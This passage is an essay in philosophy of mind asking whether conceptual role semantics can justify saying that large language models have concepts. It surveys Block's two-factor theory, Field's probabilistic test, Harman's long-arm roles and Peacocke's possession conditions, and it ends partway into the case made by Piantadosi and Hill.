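# Can conceptual role semantics justify saying that language models have concepts?

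## Concepts, content and language models

Conceptual role semantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind and language on which a mental state or word has its content because of its role in inference, perception and action. Philosophers developed these theories to explain human thought, but Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, applied the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If role determines content, and a model's internal states have acquired the right roles from text, then the model has at least part of what people have when they have concepts, even though it has never seen or touched anything. Critics answer that the model's states lack contact with the world, are not governed by norms, or stand in the wrong kind of relations to one another. In a 2022 survey of researchers in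 natural language processing, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, P(next token | all tokens so far). After "She stuck a first-class", for example, "stamp" should have a high probability. To produce text, software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

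Most current language models are transformers, which *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains step by step. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates one after another. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions in the text. From each earlier token the model computes a key, which indexes the information available there, and a value, which holds the information itself. From the current token it computes a query. The better the query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value goes into the current activation. A second component then processes each position separately, combining the information gathered there.

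When a model processes the text "Michael Jordan plays", attention brings information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The second component then combines the two names and retrieves an association with basketball from the weights. Attention in a later layer carries that association to the last position, where it raises the probability of "basketball". In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. A theory that locates content in the relations between states therefore has many relations to examine.

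The weights come from training. In pretraining, the model receives trillions of words of text and code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that really came next. The usual penalty is −log P, which is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The result is a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions badly. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and on responses ranked by human raters (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*), and they teach the most advanced models to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. Many current models also take images, and developers connect them to search engines, databases and other programs. The early arguments were about systems trained on text alone, but that description is only partly true of the systems people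 now use.

### What a concept is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls concepts the building blocks of thoughts. For the dispute about language models, a concept is a reusable constituent of thought that a thinker can apply, combine with others and reason with. An example is POSTAGE STAMP, which philosophers write in capitals to distinguish the concept from the word and from the stamps themselves. A thinker applies it when sorting stamps from stickers, and combines it with LETTER when thinking that a letter needs a stamp. The thinker can use it again later in the thought that stamps have become expensive, and can reason with it, for example by concluding from an envelope without a stamp that the letter may not arrive.

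The philosopher Gareth Evans's generality constraint is a standard formulation of the demand that concepts combine. If a system can represent that *a* is F and that *b* is G, it must also be able to represent that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, someone who can think that the stamp is torn and that the envelope is blue can also think that the stamp is blue.

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. Most cognitive scientists take it to be a mental representation, a physical item inside the thinker. Others take it to be an ability, such as the ability to tell stamps from other things and draw inferences about them, or an abstract meaning that a thinker grasps. The choice affects what would count as evidence that a system has concepts. Someone who holds the ability view can rely largely on tests of behaviour, whereas someone who holds the representation view will also want to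 find an internal state that produces the behaviour.

Theorists also disagree about how much of a thinker's knowledge belongs to a concept. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes the concept POSTAGE STAMP, a representation that refers to stamps, from a thinker's conception of stamps, the stored information used to recognise them and reason about them. On this view, a collector and a child share the concept but have very different conceptions. Conceptual role theorists cannot draw the line in quite the same place, because they hold that some of the concept's links to other concepts make it the concept it is.

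Machine-learning papers often use "concept" in a different sense. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines a concept as a discrete hidden variable behind a text, with values that match attributes people can interpret, such as tense or sentiment. Such a variable can exist without a thinker, so a researcher who reports finding "concepts" of this kind in a model has not yet taken a position on whether the model has concepts in the philosophical sense.

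Even within philosophy and psychology, the standard for having concepts can vary. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea answers a question about language models by treating "concept" as a theoretical term that allows both narrow and demanding definitions. A narrow definition might require only general-purpose combination, in which case young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals would have concepts. A demanding one might also require working memory, control over attention, and the ability to use sensory and motor systems to simulate a situation. The definition above is closer to the narrow one. A model that met it could still lack much of what makes human conceptual thought powerful, and Shea thinks current chatbots do lack it.

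### Content, reference and Twin Earth

A representation's content is what it is about, so the content of POSTAGE STAMP is postage stamps. Reference is the relation between a word or concept and the things in the world that it picks out. Two names can have the same referent but differ in content. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" refer to the same man, yet a reader can learn something from being told that Orwell is Blair. Many philosophers therefore distinguish the referent from a way of thinking of it, which they call a sense.

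A theory of content is supposed to explain how a physical state comes to be about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) separates semantic theories, which assign contents to expressions, from metasemantic theories, which state the facts that give the expressions those contents. Conceptual role semantics is metasemantic, so it is meant to explain why a word like "stamp" has the meaning a dictionary gives it. The entry on mental representation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides the job for mental states into explaining what makes something a representation at all and explaining why it has one content and not another.

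Such a theory also has to allow for error. Suppose that a state represents whatever causes it, and that a postal clerk in bad light takes a Christmas sticker for a stamp. The sticker causes the same internal state that a real stamp would, so this simple causal theory implies that the state represents stamps-or-stickers and that the clerk made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies it to machine learning, where "representation" usually means any internal encoding that a model can use. An activation's correlation with some property does not settle what the activation represents, because misrepresentation requires a standard of correctness and correlation alone does not supply one.

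Piantadosi and Hill use the example of "postage stamp" to argue that a term's meaning is not just the things it refers to. People can easily imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps bigger than a house for very large parcels, or stamps that intelligent ants make out of pheromones, though nobody has run through all the possible referents in advance. People know, roughly, that one pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that someone will deliver it. This role ties the concept to PAYMENT, LETTER and DELIVERY. The example makes it hard to believe that a thinker learns the concept as a list of objects. It is a weaker objection to the idea, supported by a famous argument, that reference depends on something outside the thinker.

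Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ instead of H2O. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst, and Twin Earth's English speakers call it "water". In 1750, before chemists on either planet could have told the liquids apart, Oscar1 on Earth and Oscar2 on Twin Earth are duplicates down to their feelings and interior monologue. Yet Oscar1's word "water" refers to H2O and Oscar2's refers to XYZ. Putnam argued that a speaker who points to a glass and says "this is water" means whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff the community calls "water", and it may take a long time to discover which liquid that is. So the speaker's psychological state does not by itself determine what the word refers to.

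Putnam's Twin Earth argument is strictly about words. Pitt (2020) points out in *Notes to Mental Representation* that Putnam stipulated that the twins are psychological duplicates, and that Tyler Burge and others drew the further conclusion about thoughts. Either way, the argument is a problem for conceptual role semantics. Each twin's states are connected to one another, to tastes and to thirst in the same way as the other twin's, but they differ in reference. A role theorist can extend the roles to include things in the environment, such as the lakes, or can say that role fixes one part of meaning and something else fixes reference.

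Putnam's other example is closer to the position of a language model. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because other speakers could tell them apart. If a model can rely on other speakers in the same way, the fact that it has never seen an elm does not by itself prevent its word "elm" from referring to elms.

### Meaningful output, internal representation, concepts

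Suppose a model prints the sentence "A letter to Norway needs an international stamp." We can ask whether the sentence means something, whether states inside the model represent stamps, and whether the model has the concept POSTAGE STAMP. People arguing about language models easily shift from one of these questions to another.

The easiest claim to grant is that a language model's output means something. It means something to its readers, and several philosophers go further. Mandelkern and Linzen, whose argument Millière and Buckner summarise, hold that a model's words may inherit their reference from the human speakers who wrote the training text. Lederman and Mahowald describe models as cultural technologies whose output has meaning derived from that text. But a printed railway timetable also has derived meaning, and nobody credits the paper with the concept TRAIN. A defence of meaningful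 output can therefore succeed without supporting concept attribution, the claim that the system itself has a given concept.

Millière and Buckner report that philosophers have largely converged on two conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must reliably carry information about that thing, and the system must use the information in producing its behaviour. Most accounts also appeal to the state's function, which can come from a learning process, to explain how the state can be wrong. Researchers test whether a model's activations carry information about a property with probes, which are small classifiers that predict the property from the activations. They test whether the model uses the information by altering the activations and observing the effect on the output.

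A state could meet all these conditions and still not be a concept. English speakers hear /r/ and /l/ as different categories of sound, so something in them represents the difference, but this does not show that they have a representation of /r/ that they can use in thought. Similarly, a model might have a state that tracks mentions of stamps and raises the probability of "envelope", but be unable to combine that state freely with others or draw conclusions from it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that models do have internal features that work much as concepts do, but accept that finding an internal correlate of something is not enough to show that a model has a concept of it.

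Attributing beliefs and desires to a system is a further step beyond attributing concepts, since a system might have the concept POSTAGE STAMP without having any settled opinion about the post. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) examines internal representations separately from the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires would require.

### What it is that would have the concept

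The claim that "the model has the concept" leaves unclear what "the model" refers to. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) lists the weights, retrieved memories, hidden instructions, safety classifiers, search processes and calls to several models that lie behind a chat. The paper says that anyone who attributes a mental state should specify what has it, which seems right for concepts too.

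Beckmann and Butlin review the main candidates. One is the trained network, the function that the architecture and weights define. Chalmers objects that this function is abstract, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across contexts to count as one subject. The hardware is also a weak candidate, since one conversation can move between data centres and one chip can serve many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin think the model as it runs in a single conversation is a stronger candidate, because attention carries rich information from each point in the conversation to later ones. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the conversation thread, which can continue even when the provider switches to another model partway through. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), Keeling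 and Street defend the character that appears in the conversation, such as the helpful assistant. Their case is conditional on the view that having a mind is a matter of fitting certain patterns of interpretation. Jonathan Birch rejects all the candidates that last over time and calls the persisting conversation partner an illusion.

Much of this literature is about beliefs, desires and welfare, and concepts may be an easier case. A model playing a pirate will make different claims about the postal service from a model playing an assistant. But both characters draw on the same weights, which store whatever the network has learned about how stamps relate to letters and payment. The inconsistency between characters is therefore a weaker objection to attributing concepts to the network than to attributing beliefs to it. It is reasonable to treat the trained network as having a standing capacity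 that it exercises in individual conversations.

If engineers connect a language model to a camera and a robot arm, the whole system has inputs and outputs that the network lacks. On a theory that includes perception and action in conceptual role, the system's states may then have different roles from the network's. The network could fail a test for the concept POSTAGE STAMP that the larger system passes. Laboratory studies of activations nearly always examine the network alone.

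### Why the training objective and fluent output do not settle it

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common argument that language models cannot have concepts because they only predict the next token. The argument leaves out later training, which optimises the model for things other than predicting text. It also treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does, when "predicts the next token" describes only the output and leaves open how the model arrives at it.

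In some training runs, a network spends a long time apparently just memorising its examples, then shifts quite suddenly to a solution that works on examples it has never seen. This effect is called grokking, and Beckmann and Queloz note that the network's internal complexity typically falls at the same time. Because the training objective is the same before and after the shift, nobody can use it to determine which of the two solutions a given network has found. Piantadosi and Hill reach the same conclusion on theoretical grounds, arguing that if content depends on how internal states relate to one another, nobody can infer it from the architecture, the data or the objective.

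Facts about training are still relevant. Mathematicians can prove that some transformer designs cannot perform certain computations, and it is fair to ask whether text contains enough information for a given concept. Such an argument has to identify what is missing, not just say that a model is "only" trained in a certain way.

Fluent output alone does not show that a language model has concepts. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine, now known as Blockhead, that looks up each reply in a gigantic table. It would converse as well as a person but understand nothing. Language models differ from Blockhead because they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But they may still succeed only where a task resembles their training examples. Millière and Buckner mention models that solved advanced mathematics problems but failed on variations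 of the riddle about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. A correct answer to the original riddle may show only that the riddle was in the model's training data. Failures are also inconclusive, because their cause may be unrelated to the capacity being tested.

Psychologists have long tested what infants, animals and patients with brain injuries understand, and their tests could also be used on language models. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a cognitive science talk, recommends these tests as a toolbox but adds that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence that a model has a concept. When a child sorts stamps from stickers, psychologists credit the child with a concept partly because they know what else children who pass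 this test can do. For a language model, they have to establish that separately.

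## Conceptual role semantics and its versions

Unlike many words, "and" does not stand for anything a speaker could point to or describe. Competent speakers share a pattern of inference for it. They infer "the letter is stamped and sealed" from "the letter is stamped" and "the letter is sealed", and they infer either of the shorter sentences from the longer one. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block, 1997) presents these inferences as a plausible account of what "and" means. Along with the vocabulary of Newtonian mechanics, "and" is one of the two best cases for conceptual role semantics.

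Gilbert Harman stated the rule for "and" more exactly in a 1987 paper, long extracts of which appear in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*. For a given thinker, some thoughts immediately imply another if the thinker, on accepting them and considering the other, strongly tends to accept it too. A concept C is AND if it joins two thoughts P and Q into a third, C(P,Q), which P and Q together immediately imply and which immediately implies each of them. For NOT, Harman requires that N(P) be obviously inconsistent with P, and that anything else obviously inconsistent with P immediately imply N(P). The same must hold with P and N(P) exchanged. The requirement about implication is necessary because a thought can be inconsistent with another without being its negation. "The stamp is entirely red" is inconsistent with "the stamp is entirely blue" but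 is not its negation, because "the stamp is entirely green" is also inconsistent with the stamp being entirely blue and does not imply that it is red.

Physics students learn "force", "mass", "momentum" and "kinetic energy" together, by solving problems with them. Momentum is mass times velocity, force is the rate at which momentum changes, and mass is roughly how much force it takes to produce a given acceleration. Each explanation uses another of these terms, and Block says they have no definitions outside the group. Block adds that modern scientists who want to understand phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things give off, have to learn roughly how eighteenth-century chemists reasoned with words such as "principle", because no modern term has the same role.

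This gives conceptual role theorists a reply to Jerry Fodor's argument that nearly all concepts are innate. Fodor once reasoned that learning a word means learning its definition in terms one already understands. Very few words have such definitions, so a child would need the concept ZIPPER before learning the word "zipper". If a child can learn a word by learning to use it, the argument's first premise is false.

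*Inferentialism* (Murzi and Steinberger 2015) treats logical words as the most important test of the approach. It distinguishes the claim that inferences determine what "and" means from the claim that understanding "and" consists in knowing its role in inference. Attributing concepts to a system requires the second claim, because the system's output can be meaningful even if the system lacks the concepts.

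In another encyclopedia entry, included in the University of Hong Kong collection, Block raises the objection that logical words are a poor model for concepts in general, because one of the most important features of concepts is that they refer. POSTAGE STAMP, unlike AND, picks out objects. Reference is a problem for the mechanics case too, since students use balances and stopwatches as well as equations, and it is hard to see how the equations alone could connect the word "mass" with mass. Most of the differences between versions of the theory come from how they handle reference.

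### What counts as a role

A word or mental state has many causes and effects, most of them irrelevant to its meaning. Its conceptual role includes only the causal relations that matter for inference, decision and the like. If happy thoughts improve a person's immunity, that effect is not part of the thoughts' conceptual role. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, compares conceptual role to the culinary role of herring. Herring eat things and flee from things, but their culinary role includes only what affects human dining or results from it.

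Block illustrates the idea with an internal sentence meaning "if Felix is a cat, Felix is an animal". The symbol for "if" has the right role when the sentence interacts with others in these ways:

- Together with "Felix is a cat", it tends to produce "Felix is an animal".
- Together with "Felix is not an animal", it tends to produce "Felix is not a cat" and to prevent "Felix is a cat".
- Together with the question "Is Felix an animal?", it tends to start a search for "Felix is a cat".

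The description of a symbol's role has to be purely causal, because a theory that explains meaning by role cannot describe the role by mentioning what the symbols mean. It also covers what would happen if other sentences occurred, even if they never do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* distinguishes theorists who count only the transitions a thinker generally makes from those who count the ones a thinker is disposed to make. Dispositions are unusually easy to study in a language model, because a researcher can run the same network on any number of new inputs.

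Block also assumes that the internal states have parts that combine as words do in sentences, to explain how a person can have so many different thoughts. For example, a person can entertain any sentence of the form "n times m equals q", where n and m have twelve digits and q has about twice as many, even though many of these sentences are obviously false. Block estimates how many there are and gets a number with about forty-six digits, while the number of seconds since the beginning of time has about eighteen. Block cannot see how anyone could be capable of so many thoughts without a system of reusable parts, but treats this as an empirical bet and would look for another version of the theory if it failed.

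### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

Functionalism is the view that something is a mental state because of the part it plays among other mental states, inputs and behaviour. Block's encyclopedia entry derives from it the weak thesis that a state has some content or other because it has a role in the thinker's psychology. Block uses this thesis against John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters, and so gives sensible Chinese replies without understanding them. On the weak thesis, the person is only one component, like a computer's processor, and we should look for understanding in the whole system of perception, reasoning and decision.

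The strong thesis is that a state's particular content depends on its particular role. A functionalist can accept the weak thesis and reject this one. For example, a functionalist might use roles to explain the difference between believing and desiring, but explain the difference between believing that snow melts and believing that grass grows in some other way.

Suppose a pattern of activation consistently contributes to how a model answers questions about the mail. On the weak thesis, this is a reason to think that the pattern has content, but it does not show that the content is POSTAGE STAMP rather than ENVELOPE or something for which English has no word. To argue from the pattern's role to a particular concept, we need the strong thesis and a demanding reading of "depends on", on which having the right role is enough for having the content.

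Using conceptual role semantics to attribute concepts to language models also requires the theory to apply beyond humans. In the 1986 paper, Block was willing to settle for a theory of human meaning rather than meaning in general. Block had earlier criticised functionalism for attributing minds too freely, for example to suitably organised groups of people, and now thought those criticisms were strongest for experiences such as pain. Block thought beliefs and other states with content might be a natural kind that a functionalist theory could cover. Someone who accepts this view can attribute concepts without attributing experiences, but still has to argue that the roles that matter in people also matter in a neural network.

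### Field's test

Hartry Field gave the theory its most precise form in *Logic, Meaning and Conceptual Role* (1977). Field started from degrees of belief, numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how confident a thinker is. P(A given C) is the thinker's confidence in A on the supposition that C is true. As Block reports the test, A and B have the same conceptual role for a thinker if and only if

P(A given C) = P(B given C) for every sentence C.

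Suppose a thinker in the 1930s has heard of George Orwell and Eric Blair but does not know that they are the same man. Let A be "Orwell is in the café", B "Blair is in the café" and C "Orwell's coat is on the hook". The thinker considers 100 situations equally likely, and C is true in 20 of them. A is true in 16 of those 20 situations and in 14 of the other 80. B is true in 6 of the 20 and in 24 of the other 80.

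Without supposing C, the thinker is equally confident of both sentences, since P(A) = (16 + 14)/100 = 0.3 and P(B) = (6 + 24)/100 = 0.3. But P(A given C) = 16/20 = 0.8, while P(B given C) = 6/20 = 0.3. For this thinker, the coat is evidence about Orwell but not about Blair. One such C is enough to show that the sentences have different roles, so Field's test captures a difference in sense between the two names even though they refer to the same man.

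Showing that two sentences have the same role is harder, because the equation must hold for every C. It must hold when C is A itself, so P(B given A) must be 1, and likewise P(A given B) must be 1. The thinker must therefore be certain that A and B are either both true or both false. The usual definition, P(A given C) = P(A and C)/P(C), applies only when P(C) is above 0, and on that definition this certainty is also sufficient. Too many sentences then have the same role. Someone completely certain both that Paris is in France and that 2 + 2 = 4 would give each sentence a probability of 1 under every permitted supposition, so the two would have the same role. A theorist can avoid this by also allowing suppositions to which the thinker gives probability 0, such as that mapmakers have been lying for centuries. Under that supposition, the thinker's confidence that Paris is in France should fall,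 but their confidence that 2 + 2 = 4 should not.

Logically equivalent sentences remain a problem, because coherent probabilities never distinguish them, even when a person would take a long time to see that they are equivalent. Berto and Hornischer (2023), in *Cognitive synonymy*, hold that sameness of role in a thinker's cognitive life must be more fine-grained than logical equivalence. They also argue that it may be intransitive, so that A could match B, and B match C, without A matching C. Field's test rules this out, because two probabilities equal to a third are equal to each other.

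Harman objected that Field's account leaves no room for changing one's mind, because a thinker only adjusts a claim's probability, say from 0.67 to 0.52, and never gives the claim up. Block finds this unpersuasive, since on Field's picture such a shift is a change of mind. Block objects instead that updating probabilities cannot explain how a thinker comes up with a new hypothesis, because a hypothesis must already be under consideration before it can receive a probability. Harman also calculated that thirty pieces of evidence require about a billion probabilities (2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion, if each piece can be true or false). No person keeps track of that many, so Field's roles must be highly idealised.

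Field's account also fits badly with Harman's rule for "and". Suppose a thinker accepts whatever has a probability above 0.85, and P and Q are independent and each have a probability of 0.9. The thinker accepts P and accepts Q but does not accept "P and Q", which has a probability of 0.81. Harman, who credits the philosopher Scott Soames with the point, concludes that acceptance cannot be purely a matter of probability. A defender of Field could answer that acceptance is the wrong notion, but would then have to restate the inferences that made "and" a good example.

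Language models compute conditional probabilities, but these differ from the degrees of belief in Field's test. A model's probabilities concern which token comes next in a text, not whether a claim is true. After "humans use only ten per cent of their", a model trained on ordinary text should give "brains" a high probability, because people have often written that false sentence. A sentence's probability also depends on its length. If a model gives each of ten tokens in a true sentence a probability of 0.5, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and a wordier paraphrase will usually have a lower one. Finally, a thinker who supposes C treats C as true for the purposes of the supposition, whereas an earlier sentence in a text may be a lie, a joke or a line from a novel.

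A better substitute would be to stipulate C in the prompt, ask whether A is true, and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If these were 0.6 and 0.2, the share for "yes" would be 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. This is still the probability of an answer, and to treat it as a degree of belief, a researcher would have to show that it stays roughly the same when the question is reworded, follows the rules of probability when sentences are combined, and affects what the model does in other tasks.

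### Short-arm roles and a second factor

Field's and Block's conceptual roles are both internal to the thinker. In the 1986 paper, Block's roles run from sensory stimulation to bodily movement and stop roughly at the skin, so Block calls them short-arm roles. Putnam's Twin Earth argument shows that such roles cannot determine reference. Block accepts the argument and responds with a two-factor theory. One factor is the short-arm role, which Block calls narrow meaning. The other is the set of relations between internal states and the things they are about, and Block leaves the exact nature of this factor to another theory, such as a causal theory of reference.

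Each factor explains something the other cannot. Block imagines standing in front of a swimming pool with his trousers on fire, thinking that water puts out fires, and jumping in. His duplicate on Twin Earth does the same in front of a pool of XYZ. Their thoughts are about different liquids, so the shared explanation of the jump has to come from what the thoughts have in common, which is their internal role. In the reverse case, "Orwell" and "Blair" have the same referent and differ only in their roles.

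Fodor had objected that a theory of this sort confuses words with what they are about. If the meaning of "Napoleon won at Waterloo" were a procedure for manipulating symbols, it would be like an instruction to look for that sentence in a book in the New York Public Library, and the search would turn up only more words. Block replies that the procedures are only the internal factor, and that the referential factor connects "Napoleon" with Napoleon. This is a good reply for human meaning, where nobody doubts that the referential factor is present. For a language model, the dispute becomes whether anything supplies that factor.

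Fodor also accused Block of a fallacy of subtraction. Taking reference away from meaning may not leave a kind of meaning, just as taking colour away from redness does not leave a colourless redness. Block regards the dispute as verbal and is happy to speak of a narrow determinant of meaning instead. The wording matters more for language models. A model with all of the internal factor and none of the external one would have something that matters to the meaning of POSTAGE STAMP, but on Block's more cautious wording it would not yet have a state that means postage stamps.

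Fodor and Ernest LePore asked what connects the two factors. If they are separate, why couldn't a sentence have the inferential role of "water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number? In the encyclopedia entry, Block answers that the theory does not settle which roles can go with which truth conditions. He adds that anyone who thinks sentences have both faces the same question, whether or not they regard them as two factors of meaning.

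That answer is fair, but the 1986 paper contains a better one. Saul Kripke had asked people to imagine that Moses did none of the things in the Bible and was an Egyptian fig merchant who spread stories about himself. Most people conclude that Moses would then not have done those things, rather than that there was no Moses. Block argues that this response shows that a name refers to whoever stands in the right causal relation to its use, even if the usual descriptions of that person are false. The response is a fact about how people reason with names, and so about the conceptual role of names. On this view, conceptual role determines what kind of relation reference is, and the world determines which thing stands in that relation.

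If that is right, the internal role of "water" makes it a word for whatever liquid has the right causal connection to its use. That liquid could be H2O or XYZ, but a sentence with that role could not be about the number 3. The connection between the factors then allows for Twin Earth but rules out Fodor and LePore's example. The argument assumes that the role includes a readiness to judge imaginary cases in a certain way, not just a few inferences about lakes and thirst.

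### Harman's single factor

Harman thinks the separation is a mistake. In his 1987 paper, he holds that a concept's content depends on its role in a person's psychology, and that this role includes relations to things in the world, even past and future things. A concept is RED partly because it is involved in perceiving red objects, and a concept is DANGER partly because of how thoughts containing it affect action. His theory has only one factor, a "long-arm" role that already extends to the things the concept is about.

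The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Block use "short-arm" differently. The encyclopedia calls theories "short-armed" if they count only transitions within language, and "long-armed" if they also count perception and action. Block's short-arm roles already include sensory input and bodily movement. For a language model without other equipment, a short-arm role in Block's sense runs from input tokens to output tokens.

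Two other parts of Harman's theory bear on language models. Harman holds that roles belong primarily to concepts, since most possible thoughts have no regular use. Nobody has a settled use for the belief that they have bathed in Coca-Cola, for example, so its content comes from the uses of the concepts in it. Harman also distinguishes using symbols to calculate, as in adding a column of figures, from using them to communicate the result, and holds that their use in calculation fixes content. On this theory, how a model's internal states, and perhaps its written reasoning, contribute to working out an answer is therefore more relevant evidence than the fluency of its replies.

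Block objects that Harman cannot handle ordinary facts about reference without rebuilding the two-factor theory. Suppose an astronaut from Earth lands in a pool of XYZ on Twin Earth and radios home, "Surrounded by water." Harman wants the message to be false, so the role of "water" has to involve the liquid the astronaut normally uses the word for, not the one in the pool. For Putnam's "elm", Harman includes the word's role in the minds of experts who can recognise elms. For "Aristotle", the role would presumably have to reach back through a long chain of speakers to Aristotle. Block says that if we remove everything outside the skin, a short-arm role remains and the part we removed looks like a theory of reference, in which case Harman's theory and the two-factor theory differ only in wording.

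The difference between Block's and Harman's versions seems to matter little for human beings, who always have both the internal and external parts of a conceptual role. It would matter for a system that had only the internal part. Block could say that the system had one of the two components of meaning, whereas Harman does not recognise a separate narrow meaning that it could have. However, Harman's treatment of "elm" allows a concept's role to depend on other people, so his theory does not require every concept to rest on the thinker's own perception.

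### Peacocke's possession conditions

Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) explains concepts by what it takes to have them. *Blueprint for a Science of Mind* (Ludwig 1994), a review of the book, sets out the framework and its main example, the concept AND. On Peacocke's view, there is nothing more to a concept than a correct account of what a thinker must be able to do to have thoughts containing it. To have AND, a thinker must find the inferences from P and Q to "P and Q", and from "P and Q" to P and to Q, primitively compelling, and must find them so because they have these forms.

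An inference is primitively compelling if the thinker finds it compelling, has not derived it from other premises or principles, and can have the concept without treating the inference's correctness as depending on anything else. Someone who accepts "P and Q, so P" only after looking up a truth table does not find it primitively compelling. Ludwig points out that Peacocke's definition explains "primitively" much better than "compelling", and that its last clause involves a standard of correctness as well as a psychological fact.

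Peacocke then adds what he calls a determination theory, which derives the concept's contribution to truth from its possession condition. For AND, it assigns whatever truth function makes the compelling inferences preserve truth. If P and Q are both true, "P and Q" must be true for the inference to it to preserve truth. If P is false, "P and Q" must be false, because otherwise the inference from it to P would lead from a truth to a falsehood. The same holds for Q. Only the ordinary truth table for "and" satisfies these conditions. Chalmers (2021) observes in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* that few theories of this kind try to recover truth conditions from roles as Peacocke's does. Block, Field and Harman treat roles and truth conditions as two kinds of content.

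The possession condition for RED includes a disposition to form beliefs about objects that the thinker perceives in suitable conditions. A system without perception would fail it, however well it reasoned about colours. On Peacocke's theory, a text-only model might therefore satisfy the condition for AND but not the one for RED. But it is unclear what it would mean for a model to find an inference compelling, as the condition for AND requires. Assigning the conclusion a high probability is a poor substitute, because the model might do so because it is familiar with the particular sentences, not because of the form of the inference.

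*A Study of Concepts* also has critics who reject the framework itself. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2010) presents the objections that the account is circular and that it relies on a doubtful distinction between transitions that constitute a concept and those that depend on factual beliefs. The second problem is easy to miss with AND, because that concept has so few basic inferences. It is much harder to say whether the inference "it needs a stamp, so it will go by post" is part of the concept POSTAGE STAMP or just something people know about the post.

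Chalmers argues more generally that the inferential relations among mental states often fail to determine their contents, because one can exchange the contents of several states without changing any of those relations. If a system had only the rules that hot and cold are opposites and that nothing is both, one could swap HOT and COLD throughout and every inference would still hold. Chalmers therefore favours a two-tiered theory. A small set of basic states, typically perceptual ones, gets its content from a source other than inference, and the remaining concepts get theirs from inferences that lead back to the basic states. A concept such as DEMOCRACY would then need no perceptual link of its own, provided that it had the right inferential connections to states that had one.

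### A framework, with different requirements

Block wrote in 1986, and again in the encyclopedia entry, that conceptual role semantics is more a framework for a theory than a theory. Its supporters disagree about whether roles consist of actual causal interactions or, as Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom hold, of rules about what one ought to infer. They also disagree about whether all inferences count, a question that leads to holism and to doubts about how the meanings of phrases depend on their parts. A third disagreement is whether to include common mistakes such as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. Block says the crucial question is when two roles are the same, and he leaves it open. In 1986 he described himself as "far from a true believer", but he defended the approach because it promised to explain enough to be worth working out.

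Anyone who uses the theory to justify attributing concepts to a language model therefore has to choose a version first. The table lists what each version would require.

| Version | What gives a state its content | What a language model would need |
|---|---|---|
| Weak thesis | Having a role gives a state some content, without settling which | States with a steady part in the model's processing; this would not establish any particular concept |
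| Field | Degrees of belief in sentences under every supposition | Something that works as a degree of belief in a sentence's truth, beyond the probability of the next token |
| Block | A short-arm role, together with reference | Reusable internal parts that combine in inference and connect inputs with outputs, and a further relation that links those parts to things |
| Harman | One long-arm role that includes things in the world | States that the model uses in working things out, with roles that reach objects through perception and action or through other speakers |
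| Peacocke | A possession condition for each concept | For AND, a readiness to make the basic inferences because of their form; for RED, beliefs that respond to perception |
| Chalmers | Basic states with content from another source, and inferences that build on them | Some states whose content does not come from inference, and the right inferential connections between them and the rest |

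## The case that models have concepts because of the roles their states play

Piantadosi and Hill defend a version of conceptual role semantics that is closest to Harman's. A word's role can include a connection to things in the world, but they treat this connection as optional. Like colour, it matters for some concepts and not for others. A model trained only on text could then acquire much of the role of a concept such as POSTAGE STAMP. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

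1. Many meaningful terms have no referent, so a term can have a meaning without one.
2. What unites the uses of a term such as "postage stamp" is its place in a theory about payment, letters and delivery.
3. People rely on such theories when they write, so human text carries traces of the places that terms have in them.
4. Training a model to predict text can recover those places, as relations between the model's internal states.
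5. So language models probably have part of what gives human concepts their meaning.

The claims about reference and theories (1 and 2) are philosophical. Facts about how people use words are relevant to them, but experiments on language models are not. The claims about text and training (3 and 4) can be tested. The conclusion also follows only if the strong thesis, that a state's particular content depends on its role, is true of neural networks as well as people.

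### Meaning without a referent

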